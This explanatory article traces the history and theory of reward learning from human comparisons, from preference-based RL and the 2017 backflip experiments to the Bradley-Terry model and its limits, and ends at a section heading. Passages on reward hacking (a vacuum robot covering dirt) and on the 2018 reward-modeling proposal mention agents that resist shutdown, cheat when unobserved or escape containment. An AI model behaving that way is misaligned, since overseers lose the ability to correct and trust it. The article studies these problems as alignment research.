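# Learning rewards from human comparisons for behaviors with no coded objective

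## Coded rewards, learned rewards and behaviors that no program scores

Reward learning from human comparisons is a method for teaching a machine a behavior by having people look at two short examples of what it does and pick the better one. A program fits a scoring rule to many such choices, and the machine then learns by trial and error to score highly under that rule. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Later authors often treat a 2017 paper as the founding one. In it, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to Atari video games and simulated robots. The method has since become a standard stage in training language models such as ChatGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

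Most of the tasks in the 2017 paper had a score that the researchers could check afterwards, but a few behaviors, including a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, had none. Those few behaviors could be seen as a new purpose for reward learning, a new way of testing it, or an old method applied on a larger scale. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of how the method works and what it means for a behavior to have no score.

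In reinforcement learning, an agent (for instance, a program that controls a robot or a game character) repeatedly observes its situation and acts, often millions of times. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward function gives a number to each moment of the agent's behavior, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total, usually counting later rewards slightly less. A trajectory is a record of what the agent observed and did.

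People usually write the reward function as a program that computes, for example, the points gained in a game or the forward speed of a robot that is meant to run. Good coded rewards are hard to write, partly because success can be difficult to define and measure. Even a perfect measure of success can be hard to learn from, because a robot arm rewarded only when one cube rests on another may move aimlessly for a very long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, but agents sometimes collect those rewards without ever finishing the task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% thought the results were less than optimal.

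Without a coded reward, a person can demonstrate the behavior, and a program can copy the demonstrations or infer a reward from them. But this requires someone who can perform the behavior, and few people can steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. A person could also score the agent directly as it learns, but this takes far too much human time when learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the 2017 method, people judge a small sample of the behavior, and a learned model scores the rest.

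### The algorithm of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, train two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes the agent's observation and action at a given moment and returns a number. The policy acts, people judge its behavior, and the reward model is fitted to their judgments, all at the same time, with the results of each process feeding into the next.

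The agent acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase total reward as usual, except that the rewards come from the reward model. This part needs no person and takes few resources in a simulator. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that one behavior took about 70 hours of simulated experience and less than an hour of a person's time.

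The program cuts clips of one to two seconds out of the trajectories and shows them to a judge in pairs. The judge can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The two clips generally start from different situations, so a judge may have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that is already falling over. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. Their instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. When clips were very short, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per clip grew steadily with the clip's length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this happened.

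The program also has to choose which pairs to show the judge. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the judge's answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and used the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in their tests it did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

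The program then refits the reward model to the comparisons, the policy trains on the updated model, and new clips of the changed behavior go to the judge. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, which moves at random, and the rest arrived during training at a falling rate. Comparisons made during training matter because the agent keeps reaching situations that earlier ones did not cover. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, using a synthetic oracle (a program that answers in place of a person), the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

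### From choices to numbers

A comparison says which clip is better and nothing about how much better, so the program needs a rule that connects choices with rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the reward model's numbers over the first clip, and $R_2$ the sum over the second. The probability that the judge prefers the first clip is then

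$$P_1 = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the rewards in one clip sum to 2 and those in the other to 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Two clips with equal sums would get 0.5 each, and a gap of 3 would give the clip with the higher sum 0.95.

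Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters until these probabilities agree as well as possible with what the judges chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left(\mu_1 \ln P_1 + \mu_2 \ln P_2\right)$$

Here $P_2$ is $1-P_1$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the judge's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the judge chose the second, and one half each for a tie. In the example, a judge who picks the clip with the sum of 2 adds 0.31 to the loss. A judge who picks the other adds 1.31, and fitting then pushes the two sums closer together or reverses their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the method as logistic regression, an old statistical technique, applied to differences between rewards that a neural network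 computes.

People also press the wrong key, even when the gap between two clips is large, but the plain formula treats such slips as vanishingly rare. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The correction matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10 between the sums, a single mistaken answer adds 3 to the loss with this allowance. Under the plain formula it would add 10, as much as about 32 correct answers to the pair in the example.

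The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' reward sums, so sums of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as sums of 2 and 1. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and the 2017 algorithm rescales the model's output to a mean of zero before the policy trains on it. The fitted rewards rank behaviors relative to one another but do not show whether any of them is good.

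The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single number for each clip. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways human choices can break that assumption. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair, and no three numbers can reproduce such a cycle. Judges may also disagree with each other. If half of them like a fast gait and half a steady one, their pooled answers look the same as those of people who have no preference, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the two groups. People still use the model for practical reasons. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert lists the conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences and finds that essentially none of them hold. He reports that almost everyone still trains on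 pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Three meanings of "no programmatic objective"

People often describe the agent in this work as learning without a reward function, or the task as having no programmatic objective. Either description can mean that a coded reward exists but the learner has no access to it, that somebody could write one but nobody has, or that nobody knows how to write an adequate one. Success in one of these situations is weak evidence of success in the others.

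The Atari games are the clearest case of a hidden reward. Each game computes a score, which is the true reward of the task, and Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent. They blacked out the score display in all seven games, and the speedometer too in the driving game Enduro. They also stopped telling the agent when a life or a game ended. In the robot tasks, they removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell, because ending a run at every fall would reveal that falling matters. The human judges worked from a sentence or so about the aim of the game. After training, the researchers could use the score to compare the agent with one that had seen the score throughout. They defined their quantitative evaluation for this case, in which a known reward function could have generated the judges' preferences.

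A reward that nobody has written yet is a different matter, since the obstacle is labor. The backflip belongs here. The environment offered no reward for it, but by OpenAI's account the researchers wrote one themselves in two hours, for comparison. Six years later the labor had shrunk further. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward code from a description of the task, and the same simulated robot trained on that code performed a backflip in all of 100 runs, as judged by the paper's own authors from video. (OpenAI had put its code on the web in 2017, so GPT-4 may have met a solution in its training data. The other five behaviors that Xie and colleagues tried, with success rates of 94% or more, do not all have that excuse.)

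*Eureka*, which is sometimes mentioned alongside this result, addresses the other difficulty, finding a reward that trains a policy well. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 16 reward programs at a time, trained a policy on each, and fed the results back to GPT-4 for another round. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. But the procedure ranked the candidates using a coded measure of success for each task, so it could not have worked on a task that lacked one.

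Christiano and colleagues gave scrambling an egg as an example of a robot task for which nobody knows how to write an adequate reward. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensors, and it is unclear what combination of camera pixels and joint angles amounts to a well-scrambled egg. A programmer could write an approximate reward, but an agent that maximizes an approximation often satisfies the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. Lambert gives an example from language models, in which two models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer either poem, and no program can check which is right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods for language models, finds that training on program-checked answers works well where a correct answer exists but fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks.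 Developers increasingly respond with written lists of criteria, which a person or another model still has to apply.

Better tools can turn a reward that nobody knows how to write into one that is merely unwritten, as GPT-4 did. The distinction also depends on what counts as "adequate". OpenAI's hand-written reward, which took two hours to program, produced a backflip, though a less elegant one than human comparisons produced. That reward was adequate if the goal was only to get the robot over and back onto its foot, but perhaps nobody had an adequate program for a graceful backflip.

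The paper's introduction gives scrambling an egg and cleaning a table as motivating examples, but none of the behaviors in its experiments was as hard to specify as scrambling an egg. The experiments consist of fifteen tasks with a hidden reward and three novel behaviors, the paper's term for behaviors that the environment does not itself reward. A reward for at least one of the three could be written in an afternoon.

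### What each reading predicts

If 2017 brought a conceptual shift, earlier papers should describe reward learning as serving other purposes, such as speeding up learning on tasks whose score was already known or reconstructing the reward behind an expert's performance. The idea of using it for goals that nobody can write down should first appear in 2017 or very near it. A few papers from before 2017 would be enough to refute this claim if they clearly stated that people should compare behaviors because the reward is too hard to write.

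A more modest claim is that the purpose stayed the same before and after 2017 and only the evaluation practice changed. Tests can differ in who answers the comparisons, a person or a program, and in how the outcome is measured, by a hidden score or by somebody watching the result. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues remark that the 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues, whose way of asking for comparisons they followed most closely, was never tested with real human feedback. That remark concerns who answers, while the three novel behaviors concern how the outcome is measured. A practice has changed only if other people take it up, so if this reading is right, later researchers should have done so. If they instead went back to hidden scores and computed answers, the novel behaviors would look more like a demonstration than a new standard.

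The remaining reading is a gain in scale, and it comes from the paper itself. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that its key contribution, compared with all earlier work, was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", and with it to teach behaviors far more complicated than anyone had taught this way before. If so, earlier papers should have the same purpose and much the same procedure, and differ from it in scale. By the paper's account, the closest predecessors, by Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, handled continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, or small discrete ones, and could assume that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features chosen by hand. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents worked from pixels. The newer experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times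 as much human time, because judges watched clips instead of the whole trajectories that Akrour's judges had watched. For an Atari game, the paper estimates that 5,000 answers cost about 36 US dollars at the minimum wage, and computing about 25.

Two of the three NIPS reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describe its contribution much as the paper does, but with less enthusiasm. One says it extends existing preference methods to problems of much higher dimension without major difficulties. The other finds the contribution "rather incremental" and hesitates to accept the paper for that reason. The third recommends acceptance because the problem is important and the experiments are well done, but does not discuss how new the idea is.

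This is good evidence of what specialists thought was new at the time, but it doesn't settle the matter. A list of contributions distinguishes a paper from its nearest competitors, so it would leave out a change that the whole field was making together. The same paper also names tasks without a reward function as the final purpose of involving people, and calls that case "the situation where our approach would be practically useful". Either the paper took that purpose from earlier work, in which case scale is a fair description of what it added, or it introduced the purpose without listing it as a contribution.

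A gain in scale is compatible with a change in evaluation and may even have caused it, since an agent that can control only four degrees of freedom gives people little to watch. The conceptual and evaluation readings cannot both be right about the years before 2017, because they give conflicting accounts of what earlier researchers wanted the method for.

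## What researchers said reward learning was for

Researchers usually explain in a paper's introduction what problem their method should solve, so the simplest way to check the claim that reward learning acquired a new purpose in 2017 is to read earlier introductions. The relevant ones go back to 2000, and the first concern demonstrations rather than comparisons.

### From driving lessons to robot swarms

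In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert perform a task and works out a reward function that would explain the behavior. Ng and Russell gave two uses for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), neither of which depends on the reward being hard to write. A machine could acquire a skill by learning the reward behind an expert's performance, or a scientist could find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximizing.

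*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made the difficulty of writing down a reward function its main argument for learning one. Its example was highway driving, in which a driver balances following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb, the nuisance of changing lanes and perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. From their own work with robots and from talking to engineers in industry, they concluded that this difficulty was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. Engineers got around it by adjusting the reward by hand until the machine did what they wanted. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng suggest that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", which is very hard to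 express as a function of the positions of cars on a road.

That footnote describes a goal that nobody knows how to write, 13 years before the simulated backflip. The method in the paper solves a milder problem. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that somebody has already listed, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and that only the weights are unknown. Let $w$ be the weights and $\mu$ the expected total of each feature under a policy, with later moments counting slightly less. The policy's expected reward is then $w \cdot \mu$. If the machine's totals come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, and the vector of weights has length 1 or less, then

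$$|w \cdot \mu - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \epsilon$$

whatever the weights are. The machine does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never discovers what that standard is. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may not recover the true reward and does not need to. It does need an expert who can perform the task.

In 2012 three groups proposed learning from comparisons, which a person can make without being able to perform the task. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that in many real domains numerical rewards are not readily available, or designers invent them because the algorithm requires them. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which Fürnkranz co-wrote, gives the example of a program that plans cancer treatment and must avoid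 a patient's death no matter what. A reward of minus infinity breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite penalty, and any choice is arbitrary. A doctor can compare two courses of treatment without choosing a number.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots, where the desired behavior belongs to the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what to reward an individual robot for. Nobody can demonstrate the individual robot's part either, and simulators are too slow or too inaccurate to help. But a person can watch two attempts and say which was better. In their procedure, a robot demonstrates a policy, the person ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot revises its model of the person's preferences and looks for a policy that might do better. Akrour and colleagues had already given this motivation for an earlier version of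 the method, and the 2012 paper's own contribution was to reduce the number of rankings needed.

Akrour and colleagues also tried to avoid relying on other kinds of prior knowledge. In their method for swarms, the robot builds its own features, although Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this work as hand-coded. The robot groups similar readings from its sensors and motors and describes each attempt by the fraction of time it spent in each group.

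The third group came closest to the 2017 wording. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli begin by saying that specifying behavior directly is "difficult and time consuming". They add that an expert can demonstrate the behavior instead, but that this may be too hard with a complex robot. The expert may still recognize correct or nearly correct behavior when they see it. They showed their judge short clips because these are easier to assess than complete performances.

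Akrour's and Wilson's groups both wrote that people should compare behaviors because they can neither specify nor easily demonstrate what they want, but neither group tested its method on such a goal. Akrour's group used two standard problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment. Wilson's group used a program with a known target policy in place of a human expert.

### The paper and the announcements of 2017

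Christiano and colleagues list four things they want from a method for tasks without a well-specified reward. It should work where people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems, and take little of the teacher's time. The first is nearly the same as Wilson's motivation. The last was a central technical concern in 2012 for both Akrour's and Wilson's groups, who worked on choosing the questions that would help the learner most.

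The other two goals, handling larger problems and learning from non-experts, are newer. Nobody had attempted problems of this size with human comparisons, and the judge is called an expert throughout the 2012 papers. Akrour and colleagues explain that their expert is only a knowledgeable person who can judge and rank, so the difference in who could teach is smaller than the word suggests. Still, hiring contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and giving them a sentence or two of instruction went a good deal further towards teaching by non-experts.

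Christiano and colleagues discuss safety earlier in the introduction, after the examples of scrambling an egg and cleaning a table, and do not include it among the four requirements. They connect the weakness of approximate rewards with recent concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They cite *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom; a 2016 magazine article by Stuart Russell, who had helped to formulate inverse reinforcement learning in 2000; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They write that being able to communicate our actual objectives to machines would be a significant step toward addressing the concern. In the last sentence of the paper, they look forward to powerful systems that serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

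OpenAI and DeepMind gave safety more prominence when they announced the work. OpenAI opened its announcement by arguing that removing the need for people to write goal functions is a step toward safe AI, because using a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a slightly wrong version of it, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) made the same argument a day earlier in DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback*. They also presented the method as a way for people with no technical experience to tell a system what they want and what they don't. They added that a person who keeps watching during training can notice and correct bad behavior, which they considered a crucial part of any safety system.

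Both the paper and DeepMind's post name an "ultimate purpose", which Christiano and colleagues define as solving tasks for which no reward function is available, and Leike and colleagues define as letting people specify a goal that is not present in the environment. The second definition is much easier to meet. For example, the driving game Enduro rewards overtaking, so keeping level with another car is a goal absent from the environment, yet a programmer with access to the cars' positions could probably write a reward for it in a few lines. Scrambling an egg meets both definitions. The novel behaviors in the 2017 experiments meet DeepMind's definition, but whether they meet the paper's depends on whether "available" means already written or possible to write.

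### The aims compared

The table sets the aims of 2017 beside those of the earlier papers.

| Aim | Before 2017 | In 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving engineering effort | Abbeel and Ng on adjusting rewards by hand; Wilson and colleagues on the time it takes to specify behavior | OpenAI on comparisons as a quicker way to specify some goals | Already present |
| Serving non-expert users | A judge with limited expertise, in Akrour and colleagues | One of the paper's four requirements, and prominent in DeepMind's post | Newly stressed |
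| Better-shaped rewards | Shaping by hand as part of the problem, in Abbeel and Ng | A welcome side effect in the paper; a main aim in the survey by Wirth and colleagues | Newly stressed, mainly by the survey |
| Goals that people can only recognize | The main motivation of Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues | The first of the four requirements | Already present |
| Preventing harm from misspecified goals | Not an aim in the introductions of Akrour and colleagues or Wilson and colleagues | In the paper's introduction and near the start of both announcements | New to learning from comparisons |

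A designer who shapes a reward by hand has to balance guiding the learner against stating the goal accurately. Wirth and colleagues name the ability to resolve this problem as one reason preference-based methods had gained ground. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward. They mention better shaping as a way human feedback might outperform such training, and as a possible explanation of the cases in which it did.

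The survey also complicates the last row. It lists four reasons why rewards are hard to design, and the first is reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing the intended task. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt and therefore covers the dirt up. This is possible but uncertain evidence that researchers on preference learning had arrived at the problem independently of the 2017 paper. The survey was submitted in December 2016 but revised in November 2017, five months after the two announcements, and it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the idea. The published version does not show whether the vacuum cleaner example was in the original submission or added later. The harm in that example is also minor, since the robot only leaves a floor dirty. The list does include a grave harm, the death of the cancer patient,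 but as an outcome that is hard to express as a number, not as an example of reward hacking.

Researchers who did not work with comparisons also worried about misspecified goals. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a designer who has clean roads in mind when writing a reward for a car, which then drives too fast in snow. Their method keeps the written reward, but the agent treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the conditions the designer had considered, not as an instruction that holds everywhere. Researchers worried about wrong rewards in 2017 therefore had at least two quite different techniques to choose from. Comparisons had also existed for years before anybody recommended them as a way to avoid wrong rewards, so the safety motive probably came into reward learning from a wider discussion of AI risk.

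### How much a stated aim can prove

Researchers write introductions to persuade reviewers, and they may add a motive after the experiments are over. But a published motive still shows that the idea existed by then, even if it wasn't why the researchers did the work. Even if Akrour and colleagues didn't care about swarms, they wrote in 2012 that comparisons are useful when a person can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behavior. Learning goals that nobody can write down was therefore a published purpose of reward learning before 2017, and Christiano and colleagues cite the 2012 paper.

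An introduction isn't enough evidence that concern about safety guided the 2017 work, because that is a claim about people's reasons. OpenAI describes the work as representative of what its safety team does, and DeepMind's authors belonged to a technical AI safety team. Christiano and Amodei had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year before. But OpenAI's post ends by inviting readers to join the team, and a company has reasons to present its research as responsible.

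Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, is more informative because he was not announcing a result. It considers a system that answers questions in ordinary language. If the system copies example answers written by people, it has to answer as they would, even where another style would suit it better. People could score the system's own answers instead, but those answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring them, which becomes expensive. Christiano proposes training a separate evaluator to predict the human ratings while the system learns from those predictions. He also suggests asking people to compare answers, because a fixed scoring scale would need continual adjustment as the answers improved. Apart from the subject matter, this is close to the design of the 2017 system.

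His reasons concern what he called AI control, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thought that methods with more human involvement were generally better for control, and that the cost of this involvement was already preventing research on them. The essay is undated, but he describes the evaluator as something nobody has yet made work well, which suggests the essay predates the 2017 results.

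Christiano gave a fuller account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which dates his first post on the subject to 2015 and describes what he believed then. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it toward the actions they judged well. He contrasts this with trying to write down human values formally. He also expected the simple version to run into problems, possibly fatal ones, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well during training and then do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

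Christiano was most interested in remedies for those problems, but every remedy he had in mind also required learning from expensive human judgments. By his account, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered that impractical simply because of the cost. He worked on learning from human feedback to make work on the remedies possible and to interest other people in them. Persuasion was also part of the reason for using human judges. Christiano had considered a first version in which a program supplied the feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

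This is one author's recollection, five and a half years later. Christiano was answering critics who thought the research had made AI more dangerous by making it more useful and profitable, so he had a reason to emphasize its safety purpose. But the account agrees with his earlier essay, and parts of it don't flatter him, such as his expectation that the simple form of the method might not work. This makes it seem unlikely, at least in his case, that the safety motive was added afterwards to please reviewers.

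It also changes the significance of the paper's claim to have contributed scale. Christiano and colleagues and Akrour and colleagues all wanted to use few comparisons, but for a swarm engineer, needing fewer rankings only saves time. For Christiano, the amount of human judgment required was the main objection to a whole approach to safety, and he hoped to answer it by reducing that amount on large problems. The paper could therefore describe its contribution as scale and still have a purpose that the 2012 papers lacked.

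### Reward modeling as a plan for alignment

The purpose is clearest in a 2018 DeepMind paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues define the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training an agent on it, as in the 2017 work, and eventually doing this for nearly any task that a person can do on a computer.

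The researchers hoped that reward learning would solve every problem that arises when an agent's incentives differ from what its user wants. These problems include agents that resist being switched off, do irreversible damage on the way to a goal, cheat when nobody is watching, or escape from the systems meant to contain them. The researchers gave a short proof to show that this ambition was at least coherent. If there is any possible history in which the agent behaves acceptably, then there is a reward function that rewards only acceptable histories, and an agent that maximizes it perfectly will behave acceptably.

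The proof establishes very little, because it defines the right reward by the behavior that reward is supposed to produce. It does not show that anyone could learn such a function from a realistic number of human judgments. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and present their proposal as a set of research questions, with no guarantee that it will succeed.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, including intentions that have no simple, precise formal definition. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Wilson and colleagues had made nearly the same observation about robots whose behavior is hard to demonstrate, but the 2018 argument relied on it much more. Some results are too technical or too long for a person to judge without help, or take too long to appear. Leike and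 colleagues propose using agents trained on simpler tasks to help. For example, a person training a program to write fantasy novels cannot read every draft, so other programs, which the person had trained in the same way, would summarize the plot, check the spelling and report on how the characters develop.

The 2018 proposal is intended for goals beyond any in the 2012 papers. Akrour's expert could not write or demonstrate the behavior but could recognize it, whereas the user in the 2018 proposal may need help to recognize a good result. The 2017 paper covers only goals that people can recognize.

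The best argument that the purpose changed is that researchers at first wanted the learned reward only as a way to get good behavior, and later had reason to want the reward itself to be right. Akrour and colleagues wrote that their primary goal was a competent policy and that learning an accurate measure of its quality was only a means to it. Abbeel and Ng were likewise content never to recover the true reward. On this view, a badly fitted reward is good enough if the robot performs well. Somebody worried about misspecified goals needs the reward to be right, because a more capable agent may find errors in it that a weaker one never reached. In the conference abstract, Christiano and colleagues say that their approach separates learning the goal from learning the behavior that achieves it. Leike and colleagues explain that this separation is valuable because people who understand an agent's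 reward function know what the agent is trying to do, and can tell whether a failure comes from the goal or from the training.

The safety motive would also remain if improvements made the older aims obsolete. If language models can write reward code quickly, comparisons no longer save much engineering effort. But that code can still be slightly wrong, and the warning in the 2017 announcements applies to it as much as to a reward that took two hours to write.

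The 2012 texts already describe the use that people most often credit to the 2017 paper, in which a person who can't write a reward or demonstrate a task teaches it by choosing between attempts. The 2017 backflip was taught this way. Human values had also come up earlier, when Abbeel and Ng named happiness as the true reward of driving. They mentioned this as a practical difficulty for engineers, while Christiano and colleagues had the larger ambition that future systems should serve human values. But no experiment in the 2017 paper involved values more complex than a preference for one way of moving over another, and none measured whether comparisons had prevented any harm.

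The documents therefore show researchers adding an argument for reward learning in 2017, rather than giving it a new purpose. Teaching goals that nobody could write was already an established reason for using comparisons by 2012, and the new argument was that writing such goals badly could be dangerous. This argument affected which problems researchers worked on next, as the 2018 proposal shows. It is less clear that it changed the learning problem itself, because a program that fits a reward to a thousand comparisons receives the same data whether the researcher collected them to save time or to prevent a disaster.

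## Whether an unwritten goal is a different formal problem from a hidden one

The 2017 program stored each answer as a record of two clips and the judge's choice between them. The record doesn't show whether the choice came from a person with a backflip in mind or from a program adding up a game score. If two judges would answer every pair of clips with the same probabilities, any learner will learn the same thing from either. When Christiano and colleagues moved from tasks with a hidden score to behaviors with none, they kept the same algorithm and parameters. On this argument, a missing score affects what researchers can check afterwards but not the problem the learner has to solve.

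The standard definitions fit both a hidden score and an unwritten goal. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Abbeel and Ng removed the reward in their 2004 work on demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues then added preferences: for every pair of trajectories, there is some probability that the judge prefers one to the other. The learner sees a sample of the judge's answers but not the probabilities, and the definition does not specify where the probabilities come from.

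Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that when a reward does generate the judge's answers, learning from comparisons is hardly more difficult than learning from a coded reward. Their procedure keeps all the reward functions that roughly fit the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the procedure checks whether these functions agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference trajectory. It asks the judge only if they disagree. The judge then compares the two trajectories many times, and the share of wins gives the difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 73% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1. The agent needs no more experience than it would with a coded reward, and the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward might be, not on how long the agent trains.

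### The assumption that a reward generates the answers

The proof requires answers that follow some true reward through a known formula. A synthetic oracle can be built to meet this condition, but a person may not meet it. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a judge's preferences if the judge always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. To make this more plausible, they changed some of the true rewards. They removed the standard robot tasks' penalty on large joint forces, because a person watching a video can't see those forces.

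If no reward generates the answers, there may be no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead seek a von Neumann winner, a policy that judges prefer to any other at least half the time. This policy may have to be random, like a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move a third of the time. Such a policy always exists, but finding it means solving a game between two learners instead of maximizing total reward. The formal problem therefore changes when the assumption of an underlying reward fails, which can happen in several ways.

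A judgment may depend on the order of events or on the whole history. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. If the agent gets out, the result is worth the logarithm of the number of coins, so the second coin adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.11. Otherwise the result is worth nothing. No fixed reward per coin can reproduce this.

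Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built tasks with this property. In one, treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already picked up a key, but the learner observes only the agent's position. Human psychology can have the same effect, since people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end instead of adding up all its moments. Early and colleagues gave the reward model a memory and passed its contents to the agent, which performed about as well as an agent that could see the missing information directly. Their labels were generated by programs and gave the total value of each trajectory instead of comparing trajectories. A program can therefore break the assumption too, if it takes account of history, and a fuller description of the state can restore it.

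Cycles of preference are harder to repair, and a group of judges can produce one even when each judge is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to reward models, discusses the classic case. One judge ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The fitted reward depends on which pairs the program showed. If it showed only A against B and B against C, the Bradley-Terry fit would put A at the top and predict that people choose A over C 80% of the time, though only one of the three judges prefers A to C.

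*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes cases in which a cycle prevents any reward from representing the preferences but one option still beats every other, as when the cycle involves only three inferior options. Some algorithms do not model a reward at all. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes one that can handle cycles and judgments that depend on history, and that learned simulated control tasks more efficiently than methods with a reward model. A researcher who doubts that a reward generates the answers therefore has reason to choose a different algorithm, which weakens the claim that the source of the answers makes no difference.

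The judge's goal may also change during training. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the objective in this kind of learning as "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop", but the 2017 program fits one reward to all the answers collected so far. Suppose a judge chooses a fast flip over a neat one in 300 early comparisons, then sees what fast flips look like and chooses the neat one in the next 100. Although the judge now prefers the neat flip, the fast flip has won three quarters of the comparisons, so the program gives it a reward 1.1 higher. The program could give old answers less weight, but it would need a way to distinguish a change of mind from a mistake.

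A change in the judge's standard is the failure most closely connected with unwritten goals. A person who can recognize a good backflip but not define one may work out what "good" means by watching bad ones, whereas a game's score stays the same whatever the judge thinks of it. The other failures depend on who answers and how, so they can occur just as easily on a task with a hidden score.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

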